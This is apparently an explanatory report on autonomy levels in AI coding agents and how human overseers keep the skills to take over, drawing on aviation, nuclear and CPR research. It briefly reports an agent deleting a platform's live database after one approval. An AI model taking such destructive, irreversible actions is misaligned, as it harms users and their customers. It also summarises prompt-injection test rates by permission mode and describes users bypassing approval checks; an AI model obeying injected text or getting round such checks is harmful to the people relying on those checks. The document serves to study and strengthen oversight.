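| Who may raise the level | The user, an administrator, or nobody for some actions | Raising the level in a hurry to finish a job |
| What lowers it again | The user, repeated errors, or a schedule | Complacency and loss of practice |
| What the user sees | The current level, the reason for a switch, the work delegated | Confusion about who is in control, and approval without checking |

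### Levels and defaults in coding agents

Users of Claude Code can approve actions themselves, leave approval to an automated checker (auto mode), or bypass the permission checks. OpenAI's Codex has a similar range. In its Auto-review mode, a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*), and its Full Access mode corresponds to bypassing the checks.

A middle autonomy level helps because, without one, people who tire of prompts tend to switch off all the checks. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode lowered the autonomy level for those engineers but raised it for anyone who had been approving each command.

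The default matters because many people never change it. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week. Large companies had to opt in at first.

The August test of the checker against human testers supports the change on grounds of immediate safety. The direct harm to skill is probably small, because clicking through prompts does not teach anyone much. The indirect harm could be larger, because agents in auto mode can work alone for longer, and someone who returns to finished work has practised less than someone who stayed involved.

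Users can't tell how safe an autonomy level is from its name. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents against prompt injection, in which text from a web page or other source tries to hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time in Full Access mode and 6% in Auto-review. Attacks on Claude models never succeeded in auto mode and succeeded 0.09% of the time with the checks bypassed. The setting therefore made much more difference for OpenAI's model than for Anthropic's. The tests left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

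### Who may raise the level

A Claude Code user can change modes with a keystroke. Administrators can fix the default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. In auto mode, the checker is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

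A determined user can get around this, but not with a single click in the middle of a job. Grigorev's deletion needed only one approval. If he'd had to type the command himself, he might have looked at it again, but the plan seemed logical to him, so he might have typed it anyway.

Osmani gives two reasons people set the autonomy level too high. One is "permission laundering", where users who are tired of approving things grant much broader access than the task needs. The other is that they see a high level as a status symbol. A team can reduce both by deciding in advance, without time pressure, who may raise the level and for which tasks.

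Permissions that never expire are a related problem. Auto mode suspends users' broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because those rules would let commands skip the checker. But the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If each rule expired after a week or so, users would have to decide whether they still wanted it.

### Who should start a switch

Either the person or the machine can decide when the machine takes over a task and when the person takes it back. Or the machine can suggest a switch and the person can make it.

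Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, compared user-controlled and automatic switching in two experiments for NASA. In the first, 17 students kept two simulated reservoirs at the right level while also watching gauges and clicking on warning bars. The computer could take over the gauges. Students who controlled the switching rarely forgot who was in charge, pressing a gauge key by mistake in 1.4% of the screen updates while the computer was handling the gauges. This rose to about 6% when the computer took over the gauges automatically, and to about 9% when it also handed them back automatically.

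But the students who controlled the switching used the automation less and missed more gauge alarms. They caught 86%, compared with 93% to 95% when the computer turned the automation on based on their performance on all the tasks. The scoring contributed to this, because students earned no points for gauges that the computer reset.

In the second experiment, 18 students pressed a key to switch when they heard a tone. They made fewer mistakes about who was in charge than when the computer took over the gauges automatically. Students also scored more points when the computer acted only after performance had worsened over two screen updates, rather than at the first lapse.

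*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison with 24 US Army aviators, who handled four cockpit-like tasks at once in a desktop simulation. In some sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest handing a task to the automation or taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In others, the system reassigned tasks automatically, and the aviator could not overrule it.

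The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked the aviators questions about it. On questions about understanding the situation, aviators scored 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 when they made the switches and 0.57 to 0.70 when the system did. Part of this gap may come from a question about which tasks had been automated, which people are more likely to remember if they made the switches themselves. Still, a person needs to know this to take over. On simpler questions about what the displays currently showed, the aviators did somewhat worse when they made the switches (0.51 to 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.66). Workload did not differ reliably.

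The aviators also spent less time looking at the automated fuel task when they had handed it over themselves. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, but they designed the automation to score only about 80% on that task, so the aviators may have been complacent.

Deciding when to turn automation on can itself be a burden. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues let some participants press a button for ten seconds of automatic tracking. For others, the tracking became automatic at the same times, but they had no choice about when. Those with the button reported a higher workload and did worse on another task. They also reported a higher workload than people in an earlier experiment whose brain activity had controlled the switching. However, a minute of help took six presses, so a button that gave longer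 help might have been less of a burden.

Results outside aviation are also mixed. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. They worked fastest and felt most absorbed when the robot adjusted its speed to how close they were. People who set the speed with buttons felt more in control but found the task more demanding. The paper cites a 2022 review in which Gloria Calhoun argues for leaving the choice to people and reports ten times as many publications on system-set levels as on user-chosen ones.

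It is probably best for the machine to suggest most switches in autonomy level and for the person to confirm them. This keeps people aware of who is doing what, without requiring them to notice every time a switch would help. It doesn't suit emergencies, and Vogl and colleagues would still let the system take control to avoid a collision. It also does little to ensure that people practice if they can decline every suggestion.

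### Scheduled returns to manual work

People seldom take work back just to stay in practice. The chess players asked for more help over the weeks, and few drivers said they switched their assistance off when they were bored. A system that returns some work on a schedule would not depend on people's willingness to take it back. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that researchers have discussed letting the system set the autonomy level as a remedy for complacency, lost awareness and fading manual skills.

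The evidence is better for attention than for skill. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display during three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks manually. Everyone missed many of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed than they had before. Detection improved whether everyone in a group got the manual period or only those who were monitoring poorly.

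Ten minutes of manual work can remind someone what a fault looks like, but it is hardly enough to rebuild a lost skill. The participants had also only just learned the task. The study therefore supports short manual periods as a way to keep supervisors alert, but it doesn't show how much manual work would keep an expert competent for years.

In Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, the level of automation affected people's awareness and performance much more than the share of time they spent using it. Thirty people alternated between manual control and one of five levels of automation, which ran for between none and all of the time. Johnson (2025) cites later work by Kaber and Endsley in which intermediate levels and switching both improved performance over all-manual and all-automatic control. Kaber's dissertation results may still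 be compatible with those of Parasuraman and colleagues, who measured how well people caught failures after a manual period, while Kaber measured how people did across the whole task. But the results suggest that designers should consider which parts of a task people keep as well as how often they get the whole task back.

A forced return can also go badly wrong. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected when its speed readings failed, which lowered the autonomy level at a very bad time. A scheduled return can avoid this if it comes with notice, in calm conditions, and the user can postpone it for something urgent. But many users will probably keep postponing it if there is no limit.

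Claude Code falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks rather than on a schedule, whether or not the user is out of practice. This makes sense for safety because it stops the agent from trying one blocked action after another, but it does little to maintain the user's skills. At Gusto, only about 10% of sessions contained even one blocked action, so engineers there would see the fallback in fewer sessions than that, and only when a session was already going badly.

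### What to show the user

At a minimum, users need to see the current level and any change to it. In the survey on cooperative steering, most car owners thought their car had the feature whether or not it did, so designers can't assume that people know how their own system works. If a student kept ignoring a suggestion to switch, Montgomery changed the color of the label showing the current mode from white through blue, green and yellow to red.

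More information isn't always useful, because the user has to read it while doing something else. In half of their sessions, Vogl and colleagues added a panel showing the system's estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. They concluded that the panel increased workload and made it harder for aviators to anticipate what would happen next. They recommend hiding it during demanding phases of flight.

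The recommendation to hide the panel has weak support, because the study's own averages mostly favor showing it. With the panel, aviators scored 0.54 to 0.72 on questions about what would happen next, compared with 0.21 to 0.36 without it. They also scored higher on handling several tasks at once, and their workload ratings barely changed. Their scores on understanding were lower with the panel, mainly when the system forced the switches.

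For coding agents, showing what the user has delegated over the past month would also help, since "don't ask again" rules accumulate one click at a time. A count of tasks the user did without the agent could reveal a lack of practice, but only a test can show whether the user can still do the work.

### Autonomy certificates

Limits can also come from outside the company that uses an agent. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. A third party, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or METR, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could then read. A developer who gave the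 agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, would have to renew the certificate.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's autonomy level by first letting it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals only, then advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level. But this method measures how much help an agent needs, which is different from how much it will do without asking. A weak agent might need a lot of help to succeed, and so get a low level, even if it never consults anyone in practice.

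The certificate also leaves out the user. An agent certified for the approver level is only as safe as the person approving its actions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that if a simple approval is all that stops an agent from acting, it poses a similar risk to a fully autonomous one. Aviation authorities certify aircraft and license pilots. An equivalent for agents would have to state what the user must be able to do at each level.

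### Settings for one software team

Osmani recommends choosing an autonomy level by asking how quickly the team would notice a mistake, how cleanly the team could undo it, and what evidence would show that the work was right. These questions address immediate safety, but a team that has to be able to take over also needs to ask which skills it must keep. Suppose eight developers run an online course platform like Grigorev's.

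| Task | Possible damage | Can they undo it? | Must they keep the skill? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming and reformatting code | Small | Yes | No | Each developer chooses |
| Finding the causes of faults | Small while the agent only reads code and logs | Yes | Yes | Free choice, except that a developer diagnoses every fifth fault alone first |
| Emailing all students | Moderate | No | No | The agent drafts, and a person approves each mailing |
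| Changing or deleting live data | Severe | Only from backups | Yes | The agent proposes a plan, and a person runs it |

Developers can safely choose their own autonomy level for renaming and reformatting code. A bad choice wastes a few minutes, and they won't need to do this work by hand in an emergency.

The limits on emails and live data have to apply every time, because a single mistake can cause harm. The limit on finding faults is there to give people practice, so it can apply to only some of the work. The team can also suspend it during an outage and make up the missed practice later.

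One fault in five is an arbitrary figure, and it may give less practice than it seems. If the platform has ten faults a month, the team diagnoses two by hand, so each of the eight developers gets one every four months. If only the three people who handle emergencies take turns, each gets one every six weeks. The team might do better to keep a few people well practised than to give all eight too little practice.

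The settings should change when circumstances change. Osmani argues that changing a payment system with strong tests and easy rollback can justify more autonomy than writing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source. If the team tests its backups and tries each data change on a copy first, it has less reason to make a person run every command. It still needs someone who can repair the database when the agent cannot, so there is still a case for regular practice. Osmani also suggests reviewing the autonomy level, risk and amount of rework for the last ten tasks done with an agent. The team could also record whether any of its members could have done each task without the agent.

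### Is it paternalistic to limit the choice?

Limiting the autonomy levels users can choose could be called paternalistic, because it restricts their choices for their own good. This objection has some merit, since users usually know their own work better than a product designer does, and the process-plant operators differed widely in the level they preferred. A limit also slows people down. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more code changes, although the people who adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

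Many limits on autonomy protect people other than the user. Grigorev's students could have lost two and a half years of work because of a choice they had no part in. A rule against letting an agent delete their data is no more paternalistic than a rule that a pilot must be fit to fly. Likewise, when other people depend on a worker to take over in an emergency, the employer paying for this can reasonably require the worker to stay able to do it. But the employer then has to provide working time for practice, and should limit autonomy only on tasks that exercise the skill, so that "keeping up skills" doesn't become an excuse for controlling how people work.

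The objection to restricting users is strongest when only they bear the consequences, as when someone plays chess or writes programs for fun. A designer who removes the help button from their app is deciding for them what the hobby is for. The designer can instead let users restrict themselves in advance. Many of the chess players who'd had the help button said they would rather train without tips. An app could let them lock the button for a month and make them wait a day if they ask to unlock it early. According to Fudenberg and Levine's model, this can help even people who fully understand the harm of relying on tips.

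Users may work around limits they resent. Some students with a restricted AI coach looked at their classmates' screens, and programmers tired of prompts turned off the checks. A team is more likely to keep to a limit if it covers only a few tasks and its members accept the reason for it, for example, that they once had to rebuild a database.

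## How to keep overseers able to take over

If the course platform's developers diagnosed every fifth fault without the agent, they would get practice, but they wouldn't learn whether they could repair the platform in time. To find out, the team first has to decide what its overseers must be able to do on their own, how fast and how well. It can then base the practice and tests on those requirements.

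Gaube and colleagues describe three purposes of oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, which requires being able to do the work. The second is to catch the AI's errors, which also requires finding faults that nobody has pointed out. The third is to work with the AI so well that the pair does better than either would alone, which requires knowing when not to intervene.

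For the course platform, the list might look like this. The numbers are only examples.

| Task without the agent | Time allowed | Required standard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and cut off its access | 2 minutes | Every time | Unannounced drill |
| Spot a deletion of live data in a Terraform plan | 10 minutes | 9 plans in 10 | Altered plans mixed with sound ones |
| Find the cause of an unfamiliar fault | 2 hours | 7 faults in 10 | Past faults from another team |
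| Restore the database from a backup | 8 hours | At most one day's work lost | Full restoration on a separate copy |

The time limits depend on how soon a failure would do damage. If students can hand in homework a day late without harm, the restoration can take most of a day, but a developer has only minutes to stop an agent that is deleting records. The list leaves out skills such as writing Terraform from memory, which the team needn't practise if there is time to look up the commands.

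### A simple model of practice intervals

A simple model shows how the required standard determines the time between practice sessions. Let S be the chance that an overseer finds the cause of a fault within the time limit. It equals S0 just after practice and then falls:

S(t) = S0·exp(−λt)

Here t is the time since the last practice and λ is the rate of loss. Practice is due when S reaches the required level, S*. Solving for the time gives

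T = ln(S0/S*)/λ

If the skill halves every six months, λ is ln 2 divided by 6, or about 0.116 per month. With S0 = 0.9 and S* = 0.7, T is about 2.2 months. These values are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured how quickly people who supervise agents lose the ability to diagnose faults.

| Half-life of the skill | Interval if S* = 0.7 | Interval if S* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
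| 6 months | 2.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 12 months | 4.4 months | 2.0 months |
| 24 months | 8.7 months | 4.1 months |

The practice interval is proportional to a skill's half-life, so skills need different schedules. Pilots retained steering better than navigation and diagnosis, so a shared schedule would either waste time on steering or leave the other skills too long without practice. The required standard matters just as much, since raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the interval by more than half.

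People also lose skill at different rates. Someone whose skill halves in three months would be down to 0.54 by the end of a 2.2-month interval. A team can allow for this by starting with short intervals and testing people just before each practice session, when their skill is lowest. If a developer scores 0.9 after practice and 0.8 two months later, the half-life is about 12 months, and the next interval could be about four months. The team would need several pairs of scores, because a single pair is too noisy for this estimate.

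The model assumes that every session restores the full skill and that forgetting follows an exponential curve. In practice, people often forget quickly at first and more slowly later, and repeated practice tends to make a skill last longer. The formula also gives no usable interval for someone who starts below the required level and so needs training before refreshers.

Leonidov's paper is an example of how easily such a formula can suggest more precision than the data allow. For pilots' cognitive skills, Leonidov assumes a half-life of four months and a minimum of 80% of the original level, which gives a practice interval of 1.3 months. A table in the same paper gives 2.5 to 3 months for the same rate of loss. The proposed programme schedules basic simulator practice every three months, by which time cognitive skills would have fallen to 59% at the assumed half-life. Leonidov relies on manual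 flying during ordinary flights to make up for this loss, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the programme.

### What the rules require of pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear power have required regular practice for decades. In eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* covers airline pilots' recent experience, *§ 121.423 Pilots* covers hand-flown simulator training, and *Subpart F—Licenses* contains the rules for reactor operators. LegalFix's *§ 121.441* covers captains' proficiency checks.

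| Requirement | Airline pilots | Operators of nuclear power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Recent work | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, in the aircraft or an approved simulator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
| Rare events | Hand-flown simulator training every 24 months, including unreliable airspeed and recovery from a full stall | 12 kinds of operation and emergency every year, 15 others every two years |
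| Tests | For captains, a check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course within the past six | An operating test every year and a written exam every two years |
| Return after a lapse | Three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, one with a simulated engine failure | 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant |

The recent-experience rule for pilots is easy to meet. The long-haul first officers in the Munich approach study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90 days, which is more than twice the American minimum. They still flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots. The rule also counts landings, which are weak evidence of whether a pilot can navigate without the computer or work out which instrument is wrong.

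The simulator training is closer to those skills because pilots have to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and complete a departure and an arrival. But a pilot who knows what is coming doesn't have to diagnose it. The FAA warns airlines that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, no autothrust and no guidance from air traffic control.

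For ordinary flights, the FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless validated evidence supports them. That is reasonable, because pilots trying to meet an arbitrary quota can end up flying by hand at a bad moment. But a policy of "encouragement" lets pilots decide how much to practice, and the 747 pilots rarely chose the kind of practice they most needed.

The nuclear rules are closer to a list of what the job demands. Every year, operators practise events such as a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater, mostly on a simulator. Every two years they practise others, including a dropped control rod and the failure of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. A plant can replace the prescribed list with its own programme if the NRC approves it and the training is based on a systematic analysis of the job. The plant isn't the only judge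 of its staff, because an NRC examiner also reviews the results after each round of tests.

Requiring a minimum number of shifts keeps operators familiar with their own plant, and anyone who has been away must take part in shift handovers before returning. These requirements help operators maintain the running picture that Bainbridge described, which a yearly simulator session could not do. For an agent's overseer, the equivalent would be regular work on the live system, in addition to exercises on a simulated one.

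None of this proves that the rules work. Regulators apply them to everyone in the job, so there is no comparable group of pilots or operators without them.

### Whether refresher practice works

Better evidence comes from resuscitation, which hospital staff must perform well at short notice but may seldom need. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson et al., 2019) randomly assigned health workers to short practice sessions every month, every three months, every six months or once a year, on a manikin that gave them feedback as they practised. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year.

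Frequent CPR practice clearly helped, but most of the benefit disappeared when the interval between sessions grew from one month to three. The study measured compressions on a manikin rather than patients' survival. CPR is also the same procedure every time, while taking over from an agent mostly means working out what has gone wrong, which differs from case to case.

For that kind of skill, what people practise matters as well as how often they practise. Both co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had recently practised for unreliable airspeed and still didn't recognise it. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested a possible remedy in a simulator. Ten pilots practised handling faults in a varied and unpredictable order, while ten others handled the same faults in a predictable way. The first group took longer to identify the faults during practice but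 did better in a surprise test afterwards.

The study was small and tested people straight after training, so it didn't measure how long the advantage lasts. But its results are consistent with the failures in the 747 simulator and over the Atlantic, and they suggest that training can go smoothly without preparing people for unfamiliar failures. A team that rehearses the same database failure every quarter will get faster at it each time but may learn little about handling a different one.

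### Planted faults

Outside practice sessions, an organisation can test whether people notice faults by planting some in their ordinary work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see a threat, and the machine displays a message when they have caught or missed a planted one.

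The planted images measure how often a screener detects a known kind of threat under normal working conditions. Records of real threats can't provide this measure because missed weapons go unrecorded. Planted images also make threats appear more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

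*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports later experiments with images of luggage, in which short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Much of the effect came from people becoming more willing to report a target. That also produces more false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

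Mitchell and colleagues propose the same technique for AI agents. They would plant known errors in an agent's output and treat a missed error as a reason to give the overseer a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's test with altered approval prompts shows that errors can be planted safely.

Scores from planted faults can mislead in several ways.

- Individual scores are noisy. A developer who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has a score of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. At one planted fault per 200 approvals and 100 approvals a day, collecting those 20 results would take 40 working days.
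- People learn what the planted faults look like. If the same images or commands keep returning, the score goes up without any improvement in finding real ones.
- The faults come from someone's imagination. A high score on dangerous shell commands says nothing about an agent that has misunderstood the task.
- Frequent planted faults can make people more watchful than they would be without them, so the score overstates how well they would do if the programme stopped.
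- Someone who expects tests may take a real fault for one. The safe rule is to respond in full until the system reveals that the fault was planted.

A planted fault also tests only one step of the job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had gotten banned items through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One officer missed a fake bomb taped to a tester's back during a pat-down, even though the tester had set off an alarm. A planted X-ray image could not have tested that search. Likewise, catching a bad command doesn't show that a developer can repair the damage from an earlier one.

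Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people will work towards the score. A team can limit both problems by using the results to adjust schedules and prompts, not to decide pay or promotion. It should also tell people that some faults are planted.

### Proposals for work with AI agents

An AI system that hands out tasks could be designed to keep people in practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for deciding which tasks go to which person or agent. It suggests that such a system should perhaps "occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks that it would otherwise have given to an AI, purely to maintain their skills. The system could also require experts to explain each judgement in detail, or to describe in advance how the plan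 might fail.

One proposal for junior staff is a system that tracks what each person can do and assigns tasks just beyond it. An agent would share the work at first, supplying templates and outlines, then withdraw that help as the person improved. Its proponents prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work.

Tomašev and colleagues don't test any of these ideas, but other researchers have tested parts of them.

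| Proposal | Closest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Giving people some of the AI's tasks | Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in a laboratory | Whether it keeps experts skilled for years |
| Recording a view or a reason before approval | Experiments on short decisions and on novices explaining code | Experienced developers approving an agent's actions |
| Rotation | The same ten-minute experiment | Rotation among people who supervise agents |
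| Protected work for juniors | Short driving lessons that adjusted help to the learner | Whether juniors become competent overseers |

Routing tasks to people can fail to maintain their skills without anyone noticing. A system that optimises for speed will tend to give people the tasks where their slowness causes the least delay, and those may be the tasks that teach them least. The routing therefore has to start from the list of required skills. If that list includes restoring a database, people need practice at restoring one, which they won't get from making small text corrections.

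Recording a reason has somewhat better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people make decisions about meals with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but people liked them less. The novices who had to explain an AI's code before continuing also coped better when they later had to maintain it alone.

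Overseers who write their reasons after reading the agent's recommendation may just repeat it, and a busy developer can ask another AI to write the reason. Recording a decision before seeing the recommendation avoids the repetition but takes longer, so it makes sense to ask for this only before consequential or unusual actions. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want the system to require more of the overseer when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, and to let routine work through without interruption.

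Rotating people between screens or giving them breaks helps against fatigue. European airport rules, for example, normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from it. But someone who rotates between supervising three AI agents gets no practice in the underlying work. To give them that practice, the rotation has to include periods of doing the job without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues also suggest.

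The case for protecting juniors' work is stronger than the direct evidence for any particular scheme. The chess and Trio experiments both suggest that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them. A company that gives every simple task to agents therefore can't count on having senior staff in ten years who understand the work. It also has little incentive to reserve such tasks for juniors, because those it trains may leave for a competitor that didn't pay for their training.

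### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

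Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. As of December 2026, organisations have about a year before the first of these duties applies.

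The Act doesn't specify how an organisation should establish that an overseer is competent. Unlike the American nuclear rules, it sets no minimum amount of practice, no test and no interval for requalification. A company could send its staff on a one-day course and claim to have complied, although a regulator might disagree. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both exam grading and power grids. But an overseer who is competent in 2027 may no longer be competent in 2030 if they have only approved recommendations in between.

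The Act's oversight duties wouldn't normally have applied to Grigorev's coding agent, because being able to delete a database doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, so teams like his have to set their own standards.

### What practice costs

Suppose three of the platform's eight developers handle emergencies. Each spends half a day every two months diagnosing faults alone, and two full days a year on restoration drills. That comes to 40 hours per person, or roughly 2% of a working year, and 120 hours for all three.

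At $100 an hour, the practice costs $12,000 a year. If a badly handled emergency would cost $100,000 more than a well-handled one, the practice pays for itself if it prevents one such failure about every eight years. These figures are invented, but to do the same calculation, a team needs to estimate how often someone has to take over and how much difference skill makes when they do.

Some practice takes less extra effort than it seems to, because it also gets necessary work done. A restoration drill tests the backups, and a developer who diagnoses a fault alone is also helping to fix it. Other demands are easy to miss. Someone has to write the exercises, vary them and judge the results, and the team needs a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Managers also have to reward the time spent practising. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets for people whose job is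 to scrutinise output, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output passes.

If money is short, the team can train fewer people, as long as one of them is always available. It can also train them in fewer skills. An automatic limit on deletions costs little to maintain and needs no refresher training, so it may be a better use of the money than training eight people to spot every dangerous deletion.

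### When to abolish the role

Some oversight roles are impossible for anyone to perform. Gaube and colleagues point out that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts a person into the process mainly to take the blame.

A fair test of whether training can fix an oversight role is to give the job to well-trained, rested people under ordinary working conditions, including the usual workload and rarity of faults. Ordinary staff who fail may just need more practice, but if the well-trained group also misses the standard, no refresher schedule will fix the role. The Anthropic testers' poor results don't show that training would fail, because nobody had trained them to catch dangerous commands.

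The test is unnecessary when the role can't work, which is the case if the harm happens faster than people can respond, if the information that reveals the fault never reaches them, or if they have no authority to stop the system. For example, no amount of practice will enable every driver who has been looking away to take over within three seconds.

An organisation can abolish the overseer's role and still keep the machine in check. Sometimes a designer can replace an impossible job with a feasible one. If every deletion of live data takes effect only after 24 hours, the overseer can review the day's deletions together instead of having to catch each one in the second before it runs. Where the job can't be made feasible, an automatic check or narrower permissions may work better. If no safeguard works well enough, the organisation should not delegate the task to the machine, which was Bainbridge's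 conclusion about processes that fail too fast for people to respond.

Companies could probably stop having people approve ordinary shell commands one by one, since the testers added so little to the automated checker. Those people could then spend the time on plans, unusual cases and practice. If a system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the company will not be able to simply remove the overseer. If it finds that nobody could do the job, it will have to redesign the system or stop using it.
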